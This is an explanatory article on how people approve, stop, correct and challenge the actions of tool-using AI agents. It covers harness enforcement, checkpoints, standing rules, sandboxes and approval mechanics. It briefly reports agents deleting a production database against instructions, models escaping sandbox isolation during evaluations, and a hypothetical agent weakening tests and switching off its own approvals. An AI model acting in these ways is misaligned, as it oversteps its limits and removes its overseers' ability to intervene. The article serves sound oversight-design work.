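# Human intervention and the right to challenge in tool-using AI agents

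## How a tool-using agent acts and where a person can step in

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with effects outside the conversation. An agent with access to a booking site can buy a plane ticket, rather than just suggest a flight as a chatbot would. Agents also edit code, update company records, send messages and spend money, and much of their value is that nobody has to watch each step.

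Human intervention here means that a person steps back in before, during or after an action to approve, correct, stop, take over or reverse it. The right to challenge is wider because it covers anyone the action affects, including people who never used the agent. It lets them argue that the action was wrong to someone who can review and correct it.

An agent's actions can affect someone who doesn't use it. In an invented example, Ana and her colleague Ben share a booking for a work trip. Ana asks an agent to move the trip one day earlier. The agent changes the booking, pays a £180 fee and cancels Ben's return seat. Ben has never used the agent, and nobody asked him about the change.

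### The agent loop

A language model produces only text, so other software has to carry out an action such as cancelling a seat. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, presents this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model decides when to call them. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." Instead, it emits a tool call, a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. The harness is the software around the model that executes tool calls, holds credentials, applies permissions and keeps records.

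Ana's task would run roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model Ana's request, along with its standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model answers with a tool call: look up the booking in Ana's account.
3. The harness checks the call against its permissions and, if they allow it, runs the lookup with Ana's saved login.
4. The harness adds the result (two passengers, two return seats) to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
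5. The model picks its next call in light of that result, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until it replies with ordinary text and no tool call.

Two of the rounds, the lookup and a search for flights a day earlier, only read information. The other three change things in the world. One moves the booking, one pays the fee, and one cancels Ben's return seat, which no longer matches the new dates and the model treats as a leftover.

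By default, Ana hears about all this at the end. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where control returns to the user only when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. The model can make hundreds of calls before that message. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and then reports success, without pausing for the user. Developers can cap the number of rounds or the money spent on a run, but Anthropic's toolkit sets neither cap by default.

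### Why the power to stop lies in the harness

A person who wants to prevent an action has to step in between the model's request and its execution. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call this boundary "the only place enforcement is possible". "Only" may be slightly strong, since the airline's own system can also reject a request, but Ana has no say in that check. The claim holds within the part of the system that works for Ana. Whatever the model concluded, Ben keeps his seat if the harness does not run the call.

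The easier alternative is to write the rule against cancelling another passenger's seat into the model's instructions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It can accommodate any rule a person can put into words, but it offers no guarantee, because the same model that reads the rule also determines whether it is followed. In Baracaldo's example, a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access control, enforced outside the model, was the right tool there. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code. It tells users that permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

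Lee and Lee compared stating a duty in the prompt with enforcing it through the harness, in a system for sharing trade documents where an agreement required the agent's side to keep certain fields hidden. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the duty was only in the prompt, and in none when the harness applied it to the tool call itself. They also cite tests of a filter on the tools an agent can see. Agents made unauthorised calls at rates between 48.5% and 68.5% with prompt instructions alone, and made none with the filter in place. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, found the same pattern in stopping a run already under way. A stop enforced by the harness ended all 120 test runs, while models that were only asked to stop, most of them older ones, did so in 28 of 120.

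The perfect scores here are less impressive than they look because a program written to strip out a field or end a loop does so every time, as Munirathinam says of the 120. The figures for asking the model are more informative. Newer models may well comply more often, but that still wouldn't give Ana a reliable way to stop the agent. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) concludes that a model is "a useful proposer but a poor place to store final authority", which seems about right. In that design, the harness treats the model's proposal as data and looks up the relevant facts itself. For Ana's booking, it would check with the airline to find out whose seat the call would cancel before allowing it.

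The harness enforces only the rules that somebody wrote, for the things that somebody named, so it is not safe by default. In Lee and Lee's experiment, sensitive values outside the named fields got through in all 7 cases. Claude Code's command rules match the text of a command, so a rule against commands that begin with "git push" (which uploads code to a shared repository) misses the same operation written slightly differently. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that one tool call can run a whole script, call other services and touch many files, so a reviewer who sees the call may not see its effects.

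Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components, and two of them are easy to confuse. Sandboxing sets the technical boundary: which files, networks and processes the agent can reach at all. The permission model determines what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. They fail separately. Ben's seat is a permission failure inside an intact sandbox, because the agent never left the airline account that Ana had opened to it. A tighter sandbox would have helped only by shutting the agent out of the booking altogether, and then it could not have done the job. (The evidence for the eight components comes from coding agents. Gertler and colleagues treat their fit to other work, such as travel, as a hypothesis.)

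Sandboxes can fail too. OpenAI reported that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised some of its own research infrastructure and third-party systems. Those evaluations ran without the safeguards on its deployed products. Some agents can also edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that loosens a test, then gives a new tool write access, then switches off the approval that governed the tool. Each edit might pass as maintenance, but by the end the person can no longer intervene.

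Whether a person can approve a tool call before it runs also depends on who runs the tool. Most tools run inside the developer's own application, which can hold a call until a person answers. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers. These operations have usually finished by the time the application receives a record of them, so an approval screen in the application would come too late to stop them.

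Even a well-placed refusal may not stop the agent from pursuing the task. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If Ana blocks the cancellation, the agent might next try to move Ben to a different flight.

### Following one action through seven stages

A harness can have logs, approval screens and an undo function and still fail Ben if none of them connects to the cancellation of his seat. To address this problem, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) bases its account of accountability on a single consequential action rather than a checklist of features. It follows that action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation.

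Permission concerns who authorised what, over which resources and people, and for how long. Ana could change the whole booking, so the agent could too, and its technical access was treated as authority. Shi and DiFranzo write that access to a customer account "does not imply authority over every traveler". The action is the particular call that had the consequence, in this case the cancellation, which a summary such as "your trip now starts a day earlier" would hide. The trace is the evidence that links Ana's request to that call and its effect, and it matters who can read it.

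A checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person or a rule lets it continue. Although it is fourth in the list, it must come before the action it guards. Shi and DiFranzo write that a checkpoint after the payment or the sent message "records consent too late". Validation is a check by something sufficiently independent of the model that chose the action. Comparing the pending call with the airline's passenger list would qualify, but asking the same model whether it had done well would not be enough by itself.

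Recovery covers what can still be undone, paused, compensated for or repaired, by whom and how quickly. If the airline has not resold Ben's seat, someone can book it again. Otherwise, the only option is a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one nobody can undo, such as paying for another flight. Contestation, the last stage, covers who may challenge the action, how they identify it, who reviews the challenge and what remedy can follow.

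The stages are useful because they show where intervention or challenge fails. Suppose Ana's harness sends only payments to her for approval. She sees £180, thinks it reasonable and agrees. The checkpoint worked for the payment, but the cancellation had no checkpoint. Its trace is in Ana's account, where Ben cannot read it, so he has no record to cite in his complaint. The system has approval, a trace and a way to complain, but together they neither stopped the cancellation that hurt Ben nor gave him an effective way to challenge it.

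Shi and DiFranzo derived the scheme from an audit of 63 public papers and documents, but they have not tested whether systems that satisfy it treat people better. They also do not want seven prompts for every action. A flight search needs hardly any of the scheme, while a cancellation that may be irreversible needs most of it.

### Re-entry and challenge

Re-entry is a person's return to a workflow that the agent is running, to approve, correct, stop, take over or reverse it. How many forms of re-entry Ana has depends on the design. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, may have them too. The 2025 essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles for a user. An operator (here the user, not the organisation) makes the plan and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any moment. A consultant can pause the agent and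 request changes but may be unable to take direct control. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs sign-off. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The same model with the same tools could serve Ana in any of the five roles. If she had no chance to stop the cancellation, that is probably because a developer did not build in a way for her to do so.

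With a harness that offers every kind of re-entry, the task would give the two of them these openings:

| Moment | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Limits the request to her own seat; sets a standing rule that sends payments and cancellations to her | None |
| The agent shows a plan | Corrects it | None |
| The booking change is pending | Allows or denies it | None, unless someone asks him |
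| The £180 payment is pending | Allows or denies it | None |
| Between any two calls | Stops the run, or takes over on the airline's site | None |
| The cancellation is pending | Denies it: her last chance to prevent the harm | None, unless someone asks him |
| After the cancellation | Tries to get the seat back; disputes the fee | First chance to object, once he learns of it |

The table is generous to Ana. It assumes that she reads what the harness shows her, and people approve nearly every request they get.

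A harness could send the pending cancellation to Ben as well as to Ana, and this would probably be his best protection. But he would then be giving or withholding consent rather than bringing a challenge. A challenge is a claim that an action or decision was wrong, addressed to someone who can review and correct it, so Ben can bring one only after the action or decision.

Intervention and challenge require different things of a person. Ana can stop her own agent without giving a reason, but Ben has to say what went wrong and find someone with the power to put it right. Following the scholar Mark Bovens, Shi and DiFranzo hold that accountability requires a forum that can question an actor, judge and require correction. A log can serve as evidence before such a forum but cannot replace it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists approval before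 irreversible or high-value transactions among the preventive duties of the organisation that deploys the agent. It places dispute resolution and cancellation windows in the agreement between the parties, as means of recovery that work "only at human speed".

The division is not strict. Ana can also bring a challenge, over the fee for instance, and when she tries to get Ben's seat back she is using re-entry on his behalf. But she may not notice that he needs it, and he should not have to depend on her noticing. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), when AI systems harm identifiable people, those people usually start the dispute. Ben can start his only once he learns what happened, which might be from an airline email, from Ana, or at the check-in desk on the day he is due to fly home.

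## Choosing when the agent must stop and ask

Ana's task took five tool calls, and a harness could hold any of them until she answered. Holding all five would save her little work over booking the trip herself, because she would have to approve even the flight searches. But if the harness held none, she would find out about Ben's seat only after the agent had acted, around the same time as Ben.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agents as of April 2026. Fifteen could ask for approval during a run, 16 let users limit which folders, services or networks the agent could touch, and 14 accepted written policies. Wang and colleagues found no mechanism that combines low effort for the user with strong protection. This is a qualitative judgement rather than a measurement, but it describes the problem well.

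An agent must stop and ask before some actions because of what those actions would do. For the rest, the choice is how much work the agent can do before someone reviews it.

### Which actions deserve a stop

An action that nobody can undo needs a check beforehand, but whether an action can be undone depends on more than its type. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) began with a three-level scale for actions on a phone: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, or irreversible without outside help. In workshops, twelve experts from a large technology company concluded that this scale was too crude. Some messaging apps let a sender retract a message for only a couple of minutes, and an order is easier to cancel before it ships. Reversing an action can also leave something behind, such as a confirmation email.

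Ben's seat has the same complications, since the airline could resell it at any time and he may already have received an alarming email. A developer therefore has to label each tool according to how long its actions can be reversed and whether anyone is likely to check before that time runs out, rather than give it a fixed label of "reversible" or "irreversible".

The same workshops added a category missing from the first draft, the effect on other people. Models seem to be poor at taking this into account. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, most of them in matched pairs that differ in one feature. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate at which models chose to go ahead by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Making the result visible to other people had much less effect, ranging from a fall of 16.7 points to a rise of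 1.7. Visibility is not the same as harm, and each feature had only 12 pairs, some of which changed more than the intended feature. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the model to take into account the effect on other people, such as Ben.

Cost is the easiest criterion to write down because a harness can compare a payment with a limit. The models in Pochampally's test responded to higher stakes very unevenly, with falls ranging from 0 to 65 points, so a fixed limit is probably safer than a model's judgment of what is expensive. But a spending limit applies only to payments, so it would not have flagged the cancellation of Ben's seat.

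Uncertainty about what the user meant calls for a different kind of stop. In an example from *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus, and two employees match the name. One check blocks the payment until someone says which Sarah and for what reason. A second check then searches the conversation for explicit approval and blocks the payment again if it finds none. The second check applies even though the user typed the instruction, because clarifying the instruction is different from approving the payment, and a single "yes" can blur the two. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, also treats an ambiguous instruction and a high-stakes action as separate reasons to stop. An agent fails that test if it silently picks one reading of an ambiguous instruction.

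The difference affects what kind of answer the person needs to be able to give. Pochampally replied to the models' questions with the same sentence, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The model acted in 117 of 120 cases when the question was purely about permission, but in only 65% of cases when it offered an alternative and 33% when it was about timing. Ana can't use an "Allow" button to say which of two flights she prefers.

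*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) adds novelty as a reason to ask. It proposes that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should still escalate its first four-figure refund. This is reasonable because a good record on small refunds is weak evidence about large ones. This rule would probably not have saved Ben's seat, though, because dropping an unused return flight after a date change is routine for a booking agent. The paper also sensibly proposes restricting the agent to reversible actions while nobody is available to answer.

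A developer could give all these criteria to the model and let it decide when to ask. Pochampally's results suggest that this works only if the rules are explicit. When a written policy determined the right answer, three models scored between 97.3% and 100%. Without one, every model asked the user less often when it did the task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. One model asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when doing the task. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways, including that in one of them the model never saw the proposed action. But a model's cautious answers on a test are evidently a poor guide to how often it will stop in practice.

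### How much work to let pile up between checks

Much of what agents do is low-stakes, private and easy to redo, such as filling a shopping cart or editing a photo. Asking before every step of these tasks would be wasteful, but a mistake at step 2 can spoil the ten steps that follow. Because checking late mostly loses time, it is possible to calculate a good schedule for checks.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, started by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, from booking a hotel to playing a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When something went wrong, they mostly followed the same pattern:

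1. Confirm: look at the result and decide whether it is what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it is not, go back through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correct: tell the agent what it should have done.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a timing model. They use the probability that the agent gets each step right and the time each of the four activities takes to choose the checkpoints that minimise the expected time until the whole task is correct. At each checkpoint, the person reviews work the agent has already done rather than approving a pending action.

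Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected remaining time is then:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm*(*j*) + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *V* is the expected remaining time if the person follows the best schedule from that point. The middle term covers the case where all the steps since the last check are correct. The sum covers every step *m* where the first error could be, adding the time to inspect the steps up to *m*, explain the correction, redo steps *m* to *j*, and continue from the last good step. No time remains after the final check, so a program can work backwards from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

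In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end if it gets each step right 99% of the time. If a few steps in the middle are less reliable than the others, the checks cluster around them.

A simpler calculation shows why the best interval lies between the extremes. As an illustration, suppose each step takes 1 minute and is right with probability 0.95. A check costs 2 minutes and catches every error, and the agent redoes any faulty block of *k* steps from its start. One attempt at a block takes *k* + 2 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.95^*k*, so the expected number of attempts is 1/0.95^*k*. The expected minutes per step are therefore (*k* + 2)/(*k* × 0.95^*k*):

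| Steps between checks | Expected minutes per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 3.07 |

Checking every five steps is best, since checking after every step wastes time on checks and waiting twenty steps wastes time on redone work. Any interval from three to nine steps comes within 8% of the best, so a rough estimate of the agent's reliability is enough to choose one. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the best interval rises to 13 steps.

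Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks of 8 to 16 steps, using both methods on each kind of task. Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. These results favour checking the agent's plan or first few steps. People also refuse plans more often than single actions.

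The average saving in real use would probably be smaller. Every trial in the main comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none. Intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. The assumed rates, between 87.5% and 93% per step, also come from earlier agents, and more accurate ones need fewer checks. In simulations, the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best version of random placement, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position.

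A bigger limitation is that the timing model includes only time. It treats a wrong email as something the agent can redo, like a wrong item in a shopping cart. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding factors other than time and making some checkpoints mandatory for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. In Ana's case, the agent would have to stop before the cancellation, even if no checkpoint was scheduled there.

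The calculation also assumes that people catch the errors they look for. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A missed error does more damage than a late check, because the timing model treats everything before a passed check as correct. If a problem appears later, the person searches only the steps after the last check and never reaches the cause.

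In the illustration, suppose each check catches a faulty block only half the time. Five-step blocks then take 1.58 minutes per step instead of 1.81, but only because less work is redone, and about 13% of accepted blocks contain an error. Checking after every step with the same level of care lowers the error rate only slightly, to about 12% of five-step stretches, and raises the time to 3.08 minutes per step. A single check every five steps that catches 90% of faulty blocks leaves errors in about 3% of accepted blocks, at 1.76 minutes per step. So if frequent requests make people careless, adding checkpoints can make the result worse.

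### Rules set in advance

People don't agree on when an agent should stop and ask. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's scenarios. Even when the user had not asked for the action at all, 52.8% of their votes were for going ahead. The models were much stricter about the same scenarios. No single set of checkpoints will suit everyone, which is the argument for letting users set their own.

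A standing rule sets in advance how the harness treats every action of a given kind. It can allow the action ("allow"), forbid it ("never"), or send it to a person each time ("ask").

It is hard to decide what counts as one kind of action. Many agents offer to "always allow" a tool, but one tool can take many different actions. Someone who always allows an email tool so that the agent can send a brochure to a customer has also allowed it to send any file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that attaches a boundary to each approval. The boundary covers what the tool call reads, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the call has, such as reading or deleting.

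ConLeash works between the agent and its tools. If a new call falls inside a boundary the user has already approved, it runs without asking the user. If not, the user chooses from a few scopes, such as one file or the whole folder, and the choice can become a rule for later calls. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files outside a project folder to external recipients, and these override any approval. Ordinary program logic makes the final decision, but a language model first breaks each call into the four parts, so a mistake at that step can still lead to the wrong decision.

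Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions in which agents had gone beyond an earlier permission 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these. An "always allow" rule for the whole tool detected none, because it permits every call to that tool regardless of its contents.

In a user study, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the usual buttons, and the ConLeash permissions were all limited in scope. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of tool calls run without a new request. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. In three further tasks, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote, but failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos".

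This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study had only 16 participants, recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and they were probably technical. It measured what they chose and liked rather than how many harmful actions they stopped. They may also have been more careful than usual. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests, yet they rarely chose it when shown the usual buttons while researchers were recording them.

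### What people did with "allow", "ask" and "never"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules protect people who don't write software. The 113 participants, all US residents from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. The overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, permanently deleting an old timesheet and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

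Each participant used one of three designs. The first required approval for every action. In the second, an automated reviewer (a model that checks each pending call) let eight actions through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, before the day began, participants set four standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

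| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Total time on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated reviewer | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules blocked the least. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, the gap was 20.1 percentage points compared with approving everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points compared with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the larger gap remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all necessary actions through. The rules cut the number of requests but did not reliably save time once setup time was included.

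The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people with standing rules faced 245 attempts at overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133. So they had said yes to about 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group.

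The reason these participants approved so much is less clear. They approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40.3% among those asked to approve every action and 46.1% among those with the automated reviewer. Part of the gap may be due to selection, since participants who had chosen "never" for a category got no requests about it. But selection cannot explain why standing rules blocked less overall, because that figure covers all 245 attempts. Perhaps people who have just set a rule feel they have already been careful, but Yan's data cannot show whether this is so.

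Approving overreach is not always a mistake, because overreach means only that the action went beyond the assigned task. Someone who agrees to $12 travel insurance may want it. All 31 people with standing rules who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it. So the figure of about 40% is not, by itself, a good measure of how much harm people would suffer. Some approvals do not seem to have been carefully considered, though. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

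The study lasted only about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake. Its four categories were coarse, and a single rule for all spending could not distinguish a requested airport ride from an unrequested lounge pass. That may explain many of the "ask" rules, although 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, which they could not have known in advance. The designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment compares whole systems and cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

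Recruitment is another weakness. Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited more participants and put them all in the standing-rules group. They could have differed from the others. When Yan repeated the analysis without them, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the extra recruitment does not seem to have produced the result. But that analysis included only 16 people with standing rules.

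Yan concludes that "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, even though it looks like a cautious middle option. One remedy could be to show users, before they choose "ask", what kinds of request they will get. Another could be to suggest narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. ConLeash works similarly, and its users committed to more rules. Nobody has yet shown that this would reduce overreach among people like Yan's participants.

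Rules also have to be easy to change. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for user permissions (not the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed) and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, which were generally better at letting users change settings but had some odd gaps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, once users had granted access to a folder, they could not withdraw it within the session. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve any in advance. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

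### How a sandbox removes the need for some requests

Many approval requests exist only because a command might touch something it shouldn't, so there is little reason to ask when the command cannot reach anything important. Claude Code may ask the user about one shell command after another when it runs without a sandbox. Anthropic explains that a sandbox lets commands run more freely within its limits on files and networks. The user then decides once what the sandbox allows, instead of approving or rejecting dozens of individual commands.

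Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. A reduction that large is plausible for coding, where much of the work is running tests and editing files in one project. But the figure does not show how many of the eliminated requests would have let a person catch a mistake.

The remaining risk depends on what the boundary covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the agent's file tools and connections to outside tools still run directly on the user's machine. Stronger isolation can enclose the whole program, but an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and an agent that can write to a project folder can still damage the project.

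Fixed limits can also be set badly. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits over relying on permission requests or the model's own safeguards alone. Anthropic also described cases where such limits failed, some through network routes it had deliberately left open, and revised its designs in response.

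A sandbox helps Ana much less, because her task is to change a booking on the airline's system. The agent could compare fares and draft an itinerary in the sandbox without interrupting her, but the harness would still have to hold the cancellation and ask someone.

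## Pausing a tool call and showing it to a reviewer

Suppose Ana's harness pauses the call that would cancel Ben's seat. She sees a short message and two buttons on her phone. The harness has to intercept the call, save its state, send her the request, receive her answer, check that nothing has changed in the meantime, run the call once and record the result. A fault at any of these steps can make her answer useless, however carefully she reads the message.

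### From tool call to recorded result

The harness intercepts calls by testing each one before running it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a toolkit in which a developer can require approval for every call to a tool or write a function that uses the call's arguments to decide whether approval is needed. Such a function could hold only the booking calls that affect a passenger other than the user. Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*, a guide to a Python framework for agents, advises basing the test on facts that code can check rather than on a confidence or risk score that the model outputs. The framework can also reject invalid arguments before review, so nobody has to review a call that could never run.

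Ana may not answer for hours, so the harness saves the state of the run. LangChain's LangGraph, which runs an agent as a series of steps, stores the state under an ID and waits indefinitely. With Anthropic's toolkit, the program can shut down while it waits and later resume from the saved session. OpenAI warns developers not to leave secrets in the saved state by accident. If a developer updates the agent while a request is pending, the old state may no longer fit the new code. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with the state so that the matching code can resume from it.

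The request has to name the tool and its arguments and carry an ID that links the reviewer's answer to this call. The arguments the model sends may differ from those the tool receives, because the harness can fill in defaults or rewrite values first. Pydantic tells developers to show the reviewer the final arguments, because those are what will run. If the model didn't specify how the airline should refund Ben's seat and the default is a voucher, Ana should see "voucher".

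When the model proposes several calls at once, the harness can put them in one request or send a separate request for each. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop* describes both options. The default is a single list, and the answers must be in the same order as the calls. LangChain recommends separate requests for new agents, with each answer matched to its call by ID. That seems safer, because list answers in the wrong order could apply Ana's "yes" for the fee to the cancellation.

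Ana can usually edit a call's arguments as well as allow or deny it, and the tool then runs with her version. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool again. When the harness requests review of each call separately, it adds a note to an edited call's result by default, telling the model that a person replaced the call.

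By the time Ana answers, the facts behind the request may be out of date. LangChain tells developers to re-read prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the action that depends on them. Frameworks don't necessarily do this automatically. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a bank transfer that a person had approved only on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another payment reduced the balance before the agent resumed. The framework, Agno, made the transfer anyway in all 12 such runs, four with each of three models. These constructed cases suggest that developers have to add the check themselves, though they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

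The test that decides whether a call needs approval may run again when the agent resumes. In LangChain's software, the test must give the same result both times. If the second run finds that the call needs no approval, the harness ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call.

Resuming can also make an action happen twice, because LangGraph restarts the whole step rather than continuing from the line where it paused. If the developer put the £180 payment before the pause in the same step, Ana could pay it again. The simplest fix is to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step. Another is to make them idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect.

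Preventing repetition is harder when the airline takes a payment but the connection fails before the harness receives confirmation. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes retrying with a unique key derived from the approval record, so that the receiving system can recognise the repeat. This works only if the airline's system supports such keys, so no harness can guarantee by itself that an outside action happens exactly once.

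The last step is to record the decision and its result. A log entry such as "Ana approved" is of limited use because it omits what she approved, what she saw and which rules applied. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the harness store all of these, along with the reviewer's identity and the times, and then check the record before running the action. The record is therefore part of the control as well as evidence for later.

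### What a denial tells the model

When Ana denies the cancellation, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result. In Pydantic's example, a user asks an agent to delete one file, write a second and clear a third. Writing the second file needs no approval. The reviewer refuses the deletion but approves clearing the third file. The model receives the text "Deleting files is not allowed", marked as a denial, along with an ordinary result for the cleared file. Its closing summary to the user correctly lists which requests it carried out and which it could not.

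The wording of a rejection matters because it may be the model's only information about the reason. OpenAI's toolkit lets the application write a separate message for each rejection and sends a default text if it doesn't. A bare refusal doesn't show whether Ana objected to the refund, the timing or the cancellation itself. A message such as "Leave Ben's booking exactly as it is" would rule out more of the wrong next steps.

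Some software offers a fourth answer, which LangChain calls "respond". The person's reply serves as the tool's output, for example when the agent asks a question and the user answers it. LangChain warns developers not to use this for refusals, because the model treats the reply as a successful result. If Ana refused the cancellation this way, the agent's summary could still say that it had cancelled the seat.

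Even a clear denial applies only to one call, and the model may try another way to reach its goal. This is fine if Ana objects only to losing Ben's seat. But if she has realised that she shouldn't move the trip at all without asking Ben, she has to reject the whole approach. With Anthropic's toolkit, an application can block a call and give the reason, block it and suggest an alternative, or send the model a new instruction. With OpenAI's, a rejection can cover every further call to the same tool for the rest of the run. That would stop repeated requests to cancel, but not a call to a different tool that moved Ben to another flight.

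An interface with only "Allow" and "Deny" doesn't show reviewers the option of proposing an alternative. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. When the agent asked for approval, four of them wanted to propose an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting its suggestion.

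### Tying the approval to one exact action

European rules for remote payments require the authentication code to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same principle to agents. An approval should come from somewhere the agent cannot reach and be tied to the exact action that runs.

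Without this link, a person can authorise things they never considered. If Ana's approval covered "changes to the booking", it would include both the new date and the loss of Ben's seat. The sample code in Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation* stores an "always" answer under the tool's name alone. By default, OpenAI's toolkit ties each approval to the ID of one call. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes software that also compares the call with the session history when it restarts a paused tool, and stops if the input differs from the original request.

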